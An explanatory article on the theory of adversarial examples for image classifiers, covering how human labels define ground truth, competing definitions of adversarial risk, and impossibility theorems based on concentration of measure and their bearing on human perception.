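# Human Perception as the Ground Truth for Image Labels in Robustness Theory

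## How does human judgment define an adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Developers train it by running it on many labeled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration is often too faint to see. In the best-known case, a change smaller than one 255th of the brightness range made a classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013, and researchers in robustness theory have since studied how much alteration a classifier can withstand and whether any classifier could withstand every alteration.

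A classifier that changes its answer after an image is altered has made a mistake only if the right answer stayed the same, and for images the right answer is whatever people say the image shows. The mathematical definition of an adversarial example therefore depends on human judgment, though many papers don't include that judgment in their notation.

### Images, norms and radii

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the training and test images are drawn from a data distribution,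 a rule that gives the probability of drawing each possible image. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static, and the distribution practically never produces them.

An ℓp norm measures the size of a change to the list of numbers that represents an image. Suppose an attacker adds 3, 0 and −4 to three of those numbers. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero changes, which gives 2 (for images, researchers usually count changed pixels instead). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, which is 4. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm. The set of all images within that radius of an original is called a "ball" around it.

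Typical radii are small. For CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets each number change by about 3% of its range, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The customary ℓ∞ radius is 4/255 on ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The MNIST radius is nearly a third of the way from black to white, but researchers tolerate it because the digits are so simple. The two norms allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.7, well over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single number by half its range stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

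Using a perturbation radius assumes that no change of that size alters what people see in the picture, but the mathematics of norms does not guarantee this.

### The labelling oracle

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) include human judgment explicitly in their notation. They assume a labelling oracle O, a function that returns the true label of any possible image, or ⊥ ("no label") if the image belongs to none of the classes. For digits, O represents people labelling an image as a digit or discarding it as garbage. They approximate O by showing an image to a group of people and accepting a label when at least 70% agree on it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) asked ten people and took the most frequent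 answer. These two approximations can give different results when labellers disagree.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) criticized earlier definitions for overlooking the oracle, which they described as a decision process that generates the ground-truth labels for a task. In their examples, the oracle for images is often a group of human annotators, while the oracle for malicious PDF files is a virtual machine that opens the file and checks what it does. The file's behavior determines its label, so a PDF that steals passwords is malicious even if every expert who looks at it thinks it is harmless.

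An untouched photograph of a cat records what stood in front of the camera, so an observer who calls the cat a dog is mistaken. But the classifier receives only pixel values, which an attacker can change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) points out that the altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, which makes it philosophically difficult to say what its real class is. The paper contrasts this with asking whether a number is prime, a question with an objective answer that people in a hurry are bad at finding. The labels of digits depend even more on people, because a seven is a convention among those who read and write. If every reader takes a stroke for a one, only the writer's intention could make it a seven, and that intention is also a fact about a person.

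*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) defines the true label of an altered image without human judgment, as the label with the highest probability, given that image, under the data distribution. The paper acknowledges that this definition works only where the distribution gives the altered image a non-zero probability. This is a serious restriction, because most adversarial images are of a kind that never appears in the data. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore requires its ground-truth classifier to be correct outside the data as well, and gives it an extra label, 0, for nonsensical inputs. People can meet that requirement, since they can easily read a digit covered in a grey pattern that no pen would produce.

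At its broadest, an adversarial example is any image the attacker creates on which the classifier f and the oracle disagree. The oracle can answer ⊥ ("no label"), but an ordinary classifier always returns a class, so read literally, this definition would count every patch of static as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require a robust classifier to agree with the oracle only on images to which the oracle gives a class.

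### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Let x be an image from the data distribution and x′ an altered version within the radius. There is no dispute that an attack succeeds when f gives the wrong answer on x′. The disagreement is over what to compare that answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

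- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ O(x). The answer on the altered image differs from the true label of the original.
- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer on the altered image differs from the answer on the original.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ O(x′). The answer on the altered image differs from the altered image's own true label.

For each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one such x′ within the radius. The robust error that papers usually report is the corrupted-instance risk measured on test images. The third definition is named after the error region, the set of images on which f and O disagree. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if it pushes x into that set. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the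 error-region definition "exact in the ball".

If no alteration within the radius can change the true label, then O(x′) = O(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. The prediction-change definition is equivalent to them only if the classifier also labels the original image correctly. A classifier that mislabeled every image, but gave the same wrong label throughout each ball, would have a prediction-change risk of zero.

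A small example shows what happens when the label can change. Each image is a single number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true label is "low" if x is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, and the attacker may move x by up to 0.1.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Boundary at 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
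| Always answers "low" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the perfect classifier, the attacker can move any x between 0.4 and 0.6 across 0.5, which changes the classifier's answer. The first two definitions count that as a failure, so they give a risk of 0.2, even though the classifier's answer changed because the correct answer did. Under the error-region definition the risk is zero, because there are no misclassified inputs for the attacker to move x to.

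The second classifier is wrong between 0.45 and 0.5. The attacker can reach that interval from anywhere between 0.35 and 0.6, which gives an error-region risk of 0.25. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions both give 0.20, the same as for the perfect classifier, so neither distinguishes the two classifiers in this example. Prediction change even counts some corrections as successful attacks. For example, the second classifier wrongly labels 0.47 "high", and an attacker who lowers the number to 0.44 changes the prediction to "low", which is correct.

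If the attacker can move x by a larger distance, 0.3, the perfect classifier's corrupted-instance risk rises to 0.6, while the classifier that always answers "low" stays at 0.5 and so counts as more robust. The same effect occurs beyond this toy interval. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always flips the label, so the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at any radius of one bit or more. Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), adds that a constant answer has a risk of only one half when the bits are uniformly random.

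If the true function O is defined as what people answer, then people have zero risk at every radius under the error-region definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Under the other two definitions, people fail wherever a small alteration changes what they see. Whether a theorem about adversarial risk applies to people can therefore depend on which definition it uses.

Elsayed and colleagues wanted to find out whether adversarial images can mislead people, and they object that if an adversarial example were simply a departure from human judgment, nobody could make one for a human. They therefore kept two sets of people apart. The reference label is the one people gave to the clean image, which relies on the assumption that the alteration is too small to change the true class for somebody with unlimited time. The people under test see the altered image only briefly. This sensible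 arrangement shows that human judgment can be both the standard and the thing tested, so long as the two judgments are made under different conditions.

### Why the less faithful definition prevails

Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both recommend the error-region definition, but most published robustness figures use the corrupted-instance definition. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes the latter as more widely used. The practical reason, according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), is that altered images usually come without labels, so nobody can measure the error-region risk.

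At radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the ball around a single photograph holds up to 17 to the power of 3,072 such images, or roughly 10 to the power of 3,780. No group of annotators could label them all. The corrupted-instance definition requires only the human label the photograph already has, and a computer then searches for an x′ to which f assigns a different label.

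Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose an intermediate definition that uses a "base classifier", which for vision tasks is the human visual system. They call an alteration adversarial only if f agreed with the base classifier on the original image, the base classifier gives the altered image the same label as before, and f now gives a different one. In the interval example, the perfect classifier then has a risk of zero and the classifier with its boundary at 0.45 has a risk of 0.10. Earlier work had reported an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suggala and colleagues prove that under their definition the trade-off disappears when the base classifier is also the most accurate classifier possible, an assumption they consider reasonable when the labels came from people. If the base classifier is less accurate than that, the trade-off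 can return. The second condition still requires a human label for the altered image, so the new definition doesn't make adversarial risk any easier to measure.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, address the same problem by arguing that the robustness radius should adapt to the data around each point, because a classifier is sometimes justified in changing its answer after a small alteration. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that no universally agreed definition exists.

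The choice of definition matters more for some tasks than for others. Gourdeau's thesis suggests that CIFAR-10 classes, such as boats and dogs, are generally well separated, whereas a handwritten one can be very close to a seven. If that is right, the three definitions should nearly coincide for boats and dogs at the usual radii, provided the classifier labels the original images correctly, and should diverge for digits. The thesis illustrates this difference in separation with a few sample images but does not measure it.

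### Sensitivity and invariance

A classifier can disagree with people about an altered image by changing its answer when they would not, or by keeping its answer when they would change theirs. Tramèr and colleagues define both cases for an image x that the classifier initially gets right, meaning its label f(x) equals the human label O(x).

A **sensitivity adversarial example** is an image x′ such that

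1. f(x′) ≠ f(x), and
2. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An **invariance adversarial example** is an image x′ such that

1. f(x′) = f(x),
2. O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥, and
3. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The first definition does not use the oracle in its conditions on x′. Tramèr and colleagues say that it assumes no alteration within the radius changes the true label. Rauter and colleagues write this assumption as a condition, O(x′) = O(x), which is more honest and would require someone to look at each image. The second definition requires the oracle, which makes invariance examples much harder to find automatically. It excludes ⊥ so that an attacker cannot claim success by scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it. Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced invariance examples in 2019, set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the attack is otherwise trivial, since an attacker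 could replace an eight with any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an eight.

Both kinds appear in the interval example. The classifier with its boundary at 0.45 correctly labels 0.40 "low". If an attacker moves the number to 0.46, the classifier outputs "high" although the true label is still "low", which is a sensitivity example. The classifier also correctly labels 0.52 "high". If the attacker moves that number to 0.47, the classifier still outputs "high" although the true label is now "low", which is an invariance example. The classifier's error-region risk of 0.25 consists of 0.05 from ordinary mistakes, 0.10 from numbers that can be turned into sensitivity examples and 0.10 from numbers that can be turned into invariance examples. Its corrupted-instance risk of 0.20 includes the same 0.05 from mistakes and 0.10 from sensitivity examples, but the remaining 0.05 comes from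 numbers such as 0.52 that the attacker can move to 0.44, where the classifier correctly changes its output. Invariance examples do not count towards this risk. A robust error computed in the usual way can therefore include false alarms and omit real failures, in both cases because a change within the radius altered the true label.

### Adversarial training and certification

Developers have two main ways of making a classifier robust, and both take the sensitivity definition as their starting point.

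Adversarial training means training a classifier on images altered to fool it. Ordinary training reduces the classifier's average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst loss that any alteration within the radius can cause. Rauter and colleagues describe a typical procedure on MNIST. They attack 1,000 training images by repeatedly nudging each image's pixels in whatever direction raises the loss, keeping every change within 0.3, and train the classifier on the results. Then they attack the updated classifier and train again, since the old attacks no longer suit it. The classifier's accuracy on 100 attacked test images rose from 0% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. Throughout this training, the altered images kept the MNIST labels of their originals, and nobody looked at the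 images again to check that the labels still fit.

Robust error measured by attack is only a lower bound, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. A certified model comes with a mathematical proof that its answer cannot change within a stated radius of an image. Suggala and colleagues describe the usual method. Researchers compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the ball of that radius, and if the bound is low enough, no alteration inside the ball can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues examine an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, meaning that for 87% of the test images, it provably gives the test label to every image in the ball. The proof is about the model f, and people contribute only the label of the image at the centre.

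## Do the impossibility theorems apply to people too?

Mathematically, a person who labels images is a classifier. Since 2018, researchers have proved several limits on how robust a classifier can be, and the proofs use no facts about neural networks. A limit that holds for every rule for assigning labels to images also holds for the rule a person follows. Yet people seem unaffected by the perturbations that fool models.

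### Concentration of measure

These theorems depend on a fact about long lists of numbers. Slightly more than half of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses contain at most 5,000 heads. Changing up to 150 of the tosses, or 1.5%, can turn any sequence with at most 5,150 heads into one with at most 5,000. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, so about 99.9% of all sequences have at most 5,150 heads and can be changed in this way.

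The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, contains every point within distance ε of A. A space has concentration of measure if every set of non-negligible probability, whatever its shape, has an expansion that covers almost the whole space at a small ε. On the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1, the points within 0.1 of one hemisphere, measured along the surface, cover 55% of the area. On the corresponding sphere in 1,000 dimensions, they cover at least 99.6%, according to a bound used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes expand least, implies that any set covering half of the sphere expands at least as much as a hemisphere does.

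*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) lists many other spaces with this property, including the cube, Gaussian noise and any list of independent entries. In a list of n such entries, the number of changes needed grows only in proportion to √n, so the fraction of the list that must change shrinks as n grows.

### Theorems about error regions

Let μ(A) be the probability that an image from the data distribution falls in the set A. The concentration function is

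h(μ, α, ε) = the smallest μ(E_ε) among all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α.

Mahloujifar and colleagues connected this function to robustness, and Zhang and Evans state the connection as an equation. Among classifiers whose ordinary error is at least α, the greatest possible robustness is 1 − h(μ, α, ε), where robustness means one minus the error-region risk. The proof is short:

1. Let E be the error region of a classifier f. Its ordinary error is μ(E).
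2. An attacker succeeds on x exactly when some image within ε of x lies in E, which means that x lies in E_ε. The error-region risk is therefore μ(E_ε).
3. If μ(E) ≥ α, then μ(E_ε) ≥ h(μ, α, ε) by the definition of h, so the robustness of f is at most 1 − h(μ, α, ε).
4. Some classifier reaches this limit. Take the set E that expands least, and let f agree with the oracle outside E and give a wrong label inside it. (If no set expands least, classifiers can still come as close to the limit as one likes.)

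The true labels drop out of the formula, which Zhang and Evans consider a defect.

Suppose, unrealistically, that an image consisted of 3,072 independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ℓ2 changes, h is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ(t) is the probability that a single draw falls below t. With an error of 5%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.64. Expanding the error region by 1.64 makes it cover half the probability, and expanding it by 4 makes it cover 99%. The typical length of such an image is √3,072, or about 55, so a change of 4 is about 7% of that length. Reducing the error to one in a million only raises the change needed for 99% coverage from 4 to 7.1.

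This theorem does not constrain the labelling oracle, because the oracle's error region is empty by definition. But if a single annotator disagrees with the agreed label on 5% of images, that person's error region has probability 0.05 and their risk is at least h(μ, 0.05, ε), just as it would be for a neural network. The theorem would also apply to a second panel of annotators if that panel disagreed with the first on some images.

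If images are concentrated, almost every image has a neighbour that this annotator labels differently from the group. This is milder than it sounds, because the neighbour could be an ordinary ambiguous picture, and the annotator's mistake could be keeping the original image's label when the group would change it.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference between a tiny error and none. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network saw 50 million training points and made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But an attack confined to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A simpler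 network whose form suited the task, trained on an unlimited supply of points, had zero error and no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues could confirm the zero error from the network's coefficients.

### Theorems about any division into classes

The geometric argument does not require E to be a set of mistakes. Let E be all the images that people do not call a cat. If E holds at least half of the probability in a concentrated space, its expansion covers nearly everything. Most cat images then lie close to an image that people call something else, unless cats are so rare that they fit into the small remainder. The argument applies to the human oracle because it works for any way of dividing images into classes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes the result for spheres, balls and cubes: if a few classes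 of non-negligible size divide up the space, most points have a near neighbour in another class.

Photographs are not uniform points on a sphere, so researchers have tried to make the assumption more realistic. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces the images. The generator takes d independent draws from a bell curve, called the latent vector, and turns them into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. It is smooth with constant L if moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most L times t. Provided that no class has more than half of the probability, a change of size η can move at least this share of images into another class:

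1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L the share is 83%. If L is 1 and we scale the pictures to the same average length as the latent vectors, about √d, a change of 2L is 20% of that length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000. The limit also tightens as the number of classes grows.

In this theorem, the classifier only divides the images, so a person can take its place. The generator could have produced the altered picture itself, so the result is not about strange patterns of noise. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes fool people too, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector can produce the distribution of natural images.

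They also prove a theorem about pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and each class makes up at most 1/2 − δ of the images, then a single change of size η alters both answers on at least the share above minus 2δ. If one classifier is a person and the other is a model that disagrees with the person on 5% of images, a single change of size 2L alters both answers on at least 73% of images. Under these assumptions, many of the changes that alter a good model's answer would also alter the person's.

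Shafahi and colleagues do without a generator and instead limit how tightly each class may cluster. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, let V_c be the highest density that the images of class c reach anywhere, as a multiple of the uniform density. Take any classifier that labels at most half of the sphere as c. A random image from class c is then either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

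1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The points that the classifier does not label c cover at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, at most a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere is more than ε away from all of these points. An image from class c that is both correctly classified and safe from attack must lie in this far region, and the probability that an image drawn from class c lies there is at most V_c times the region's size. The oracle never misclassifies an image, so any class c image outside the region must be near a point that the oracle labels differently.

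Moderate clustering makes little difference. In 1,000 dimensions, if a class is spread evenly over half of the sphere, 99% of its images are within about 0.1 of another label. If it is spread evenly over only a millionth of the sphere, V_c is a million, but the distance rises only to 0.19. But a density that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions can cancel the exponential term in the bound, leaving no guarantee that another label is nearby. Shafahi and colleagues list this as one way to escape the theorems' limits on robustness.

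Shafahi and colleagues prove similar bounds for the cube of images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For ℓ2 changes, the bound does not depend on the number of pixels. If a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough to alter the label of more than 99.9% of its images. For comparison, opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart. The bound for ℓ∞ changes is much weaker, because some ways of dividing the cube leave few images near a boundary. For example, if one class contains every image whose first value is below 0.5, changing all the values by up to 8/255 brings only another 3% of the cube into that class, since only the first value matters. The bound is stronger when there are many classes. If a thousand equal classes each fill their part of the cube evenly, a sharper form of the bound guarantees that an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can alter the label of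 about 12% of the images in a class.

### Dai and Gifford's theorem

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) avoids assumptions about the data by considering every possible digital image of a given size and counting each one once. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of N = 150,528 numbers. At 8 bits, each number has 256 possible values, so there are about 10 to the power of 362,500 images. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images. If no class is empty, at most one class is not interesting.

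The impossibility theorems imply that, for any c > 0, the share of an interesting class that is robust to every change of up to 2 + c√N numbers is less than 2·exp(−2c²). Setting that share to 1% gives c = 1.63. For a 224 by 224 image, √N is 388, so the limit is about 634 numbers, or 0.4% of the total. For any classifier of such images, including a person, fewer than 1% of the images in an interesting class are robust to every change of that size.

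The proof treats the images as points in a network called a Hamming graph, in which a line joins two images if they differ in exactly one value. The number of steps between two images is then the number of values an attacker must change to turn one into the other.

1. Let C be an interesting class and R the set of its members that withstand any 634 changes. No path of 634 steps from R leads out of C, so every image within 634 steps of R belongs to C.
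2. A theorem of Harper's shows that sets in a Hamming graph must grow quickly. It compares them with tosses of a possibly biased coin. If R contains the same share of all images as the probability of getting at most r heads in N tosses, then k steps enlarge it to at least the probability of at most r + k heads, for the bias that makes this smallest.
3. The number of heads varies by only about √N, as in the example of 10,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such variation, implies that 634 steps make a set more than 100 times larger, as long as the enlarged set contains at most half of all images.
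4. The enlarged set lies inside C, so it does contain at most half. If R were 1% of C or more, the enlarged set would be larger than C, which is impossible.

If the argument counts whole pixels, the bound is 367 of the 50,176 pixels. For ℓ2 changes, Dai and Gifford treat each stored image as a small cell of the continuous cube, with a diameter of √N/256, or 1.5. The proof constructs a path from the image to a random point in its cell, then by up to 3.3 to a point in a cell of another class, and finally to the stored image in that cell. The total length is about 6.3, whereas two random images are typically about 159 apart. For ℓ∞ the bound isn't useful, because it approaches 1, the full range from black to white.

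The limit of 634 could perhaps be lowered, but not by much more than a constant factor. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that adds up all the numbers in an image and answers "dark" if the total is below N/2. At least half of the images it labels "dark" keep that label after any 46 changes, and that number also grows in proportion to √N.

The same classifier shows how little the theorem implies about photographs. A photograph whose numbers average 0.4 is dark, and its total is about 15,000 below the threshold. Each change adds at most 1, so an attacker must change at least 15,000 numbers. But more than 99% of the dark images are static whose numbers average between 0.498 and 0.5, which is easy to push over the threshold. The theorem weights all possible images equally, and almost none of them are natural, so every photograph ever taken could belong to the robust 1%.

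### A person in a room

To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room with a monitor. When an image arrives, a computer checks whether the person has seen it before and, if so, returns the earlier label. Otherwise the monitor displays the image, and the person chooses one label from a list or gives no label. The computer reuses earlier labels because the theorem requires a fixed answer for each image, and a person might answer differently on a second viewing. Dai and Gifford point out that someone could build this arrangement, so it is not merely an abstraction. No one could live long enough to label every image, but the theorem holds for any set of answers the person might give.

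They then assume that the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is reasonable if static gets no label. The labelled images together then form an interesting class, so an attacker can turn more than 99% of them into unlabelled images by changing at most 634 numbers.

Dai and Gifford interpret labels as a stand-in for meaning, so that a tiny fluctuation can erase the meaning of most meaningful images, and that meaning must itself have come from a tiny fluctuation. They compare this with people's sensitivity to line drawings, and show that a faint drawing of a parachute is recognizable over both a photograph and static. The comparison works well when changes are measured by the number of pixels changed. A line one pixel wide and 1.6 times as long as the image is wide covers about 367 pixels, and people can draw a recognizable object with a line not much longer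 than that. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that the comparison works less well for ℓ2 changes. Drawing the same line by changing all three colour values from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 33, far above 6.3.

These changes are small in norm but plainly visible, unlike those in most work on adversarial examples. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to every small change, because people are not. They suggest training models explicitly on the small changes that people are sensitive to.

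The room argument also guarantees only that a labelled image can lose its label, not that a cat can become a dog. A lost label does not count as an invariance adversarial example. The theorem also applies to the class "cat" alone, but the nearby image outside that class might again be one that the person would leave unlabelled. Shafahi and colleagues similarly point out that if a classifier can output "don't know", the region it labels can be too small for some of their guarantees to apply, although an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into "don't know".

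### Three ways out

The theorems are consistent with people's apparent robustness if natural images violate the assumptions. Each theorem assumes that the images are spread out, whether through a concentrated distribution, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, a limited density or a uniform count. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated the concentration of standard image collections. In most settings, the resulting limit on robustness was far above what the best models achieved, so people could be more robust than those models without exceeding it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) cites human vision as a reason to doubt that the impossibility results describe natural images, and constructs a distribution for which the sphere bound guarantees nothing.

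Alternatively, people's answers may change. The class-partition theorems would then be correct about people, but people would not be wrong, because the true label changes with their answer. This is easiest to accept for sparse drawings and for images that are mostly static, where a few hundred numbers can encode everything a person recognizes.

Finally, the theorems may concern larger changes than researchers use. For images of CIFAR-10's size, Dai and Gifford's ℓ2 limit at 1% is 3.7, about seven times the usual radius of 0.5. Using a trained generator, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that changes of up to 10% of an image's length are enough to alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. In their experiments, an adversarially trained model failed as often with changes of 0.2%. A person could therefore be 50 times as robust as that model without contradicting the estimate.

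The margin seems to disappear for larger images. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 image by the usual 4/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 6.1, almost equal to Dai and Gifford's limit of 6.3. But their theorem does not specify how the change is distributed over the image. A change of ℓ2 length 6.3 confined to a few hundred numbers must alter some of them by far more than 4/255, so it would break the ℓ∞ rule.

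## What does human robustness prove about natural images?

People recognize objects in photographs easily, and faint perturbations do not seem to bother them. Pal and colleagues treat this as evidence about the photographs themselves, since a person who labels images is a classifier. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. People label natural images accurately.
2. Small perturbations rarely change people's answers.
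3. Therefore, a robust classifier for natural images exists.
4. Therefore, natural images do not follow a distribution for which robustness is impossible.

Line 3 follows by addition. If people mislabel 3% of images, and some perturbation within the radius would change their answer on another 2%, their robust error is at most 5%. But premise 2 has to cover every perturbation within the radius, not just the ones researchers have made to fool neural networks, because people might be fooled by different ones.

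Line 4 follows because the impossibility theorems assume that images are spread out. If any classifier, human or not, has a lower robust error than a theorem allows, then natural images violate that theorem's assumption. This argument applies only to the norm and radius at which people are robust. If people withstand every ℓ2 change of size 0.5, a theorem about changes of size 5 could still be true of them. The argument also does not refute Dai and Gifford's theorem, which is not about natural images in particular.

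### Robust classes fill little of the space

Pal and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about volume. They use the corrupted-instance definition of risk and measure changes to an image in the ℓ2 norm. They scale the images to fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, where n is the number of values in an image.

They call a class concentrated if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε). Their Theorem 2.1 states that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at radius ε, then at least one class is concentrated, with C equal to the volume of the region where the classifier gives that class's label. If the K classes are equally common, all of them are concentrated, with Kδ in place of δ and C equal to the volume of the largest such region.

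The proof has three steps:

1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class, say "cat", has a robust error of at most δ.
2. Let A be the set of all images that the classifier labels "cat". A cat photograph is safe from attack only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. The images with this property form the core of A, and the core contains at least 1 − δ of the cat photographs.
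3. If we expand the core by ε, it still fits inside A. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined shapes, then gives Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(unit ball)^(1/n) ≤ Vol(A)^(1/n). Since A fits inside the unit ball, it follows that Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

The factor (1 − ε)^n is easiest to understand when A is a ball of radius 1. The points at least 0.01 from its surface form a ball of radius 0.99. Volume in 3,072 dimensions grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the smaller ball has 0.99^3072, or about 4×10⁻¹⁴, of the original volume. Almost all of the volume is therefore within 0.01 of the surface. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality implies that no other shape of the same volume keeps a larger share of it when shrunk by the same distance.

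If cat photographs were spread evenly over A, the set of all images a classifier calls a cat, nearly all of them would lie close to its edge, where a small change could alter the label. They can be robust only if they are concentrated in its core, away from the edge. Fitting the cube of CIFAR-10 images into a unit ball requires dividing all distances by 27.7, which reduces the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 0.018. At that radius, the core has at most about 5×10⁻²⁵ of the volume of A.

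In high dimensions, however, a set can easily have a tiny volume. For technical reasons, Pal and colleagues assume that every image lies inside the unit ball, at least 0.1 from its surface. A ball of radius 0.9 has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the unit ball's volume, so this assumption confines the images to a tiny part of the space even without human labels. Human robustness also implies that the photographs people classify robustly must be a tiny part of A, the set of all images to which people would give the same label.

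### Two meanings of "concentration"

The theorem's property is that nearly all the probability lies in a tiny part of the space. It is best called small-volume concentration, to distinguish it from concentration of measure, which is about how quickly sets expand. Concentration of measure is what makes robustness impossible in several of the theorems.

A distribution can have concentration of measure, small-volume concentration, or both. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have only the first, because they fill the whole sphere. Two tight clusters far apart have only the second, because slightly expanding a set that contains only one cluster doesn't reach the other. In high dimensions, points spread evenly over the ball of radius 0.9 have both. They occupy a tiny part of the unit ball, and slightly expanding any half of them covers nearly all the rest.

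Recent measurements fit the idea that natural images occupy very little of the space of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class with images that a network confidently assigns to that class. They found these images by starting from static and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which each collection varies, on a scale from 1 to 3,072. The estimate was about 10 for the photographs and about 3,060 for the images accepted by a standard network. For the most robust of the 18 networks they compared, it was still about 250. Most of the images the networks accepted looked like static to people, although a few from the most robust networks were recognizable.

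This is evidence about photographs more than about human perception. Salvatore and colleagues did not sample the images that people would accept as a cat, which include many that no camera would produce. If people resist every small change, the set of images they call a cat must contain a small ball, of the full 3,072 dimensions, around every cat photograph. The comparison is therefore between images that occur and images that a classifier would accept.

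### Small volume is not enough

The converse of Theorem 2.1 is false, so small-volume concentration does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues point out that all the classes might occupy the same small set, which would make even unperturbed images hard to classify.

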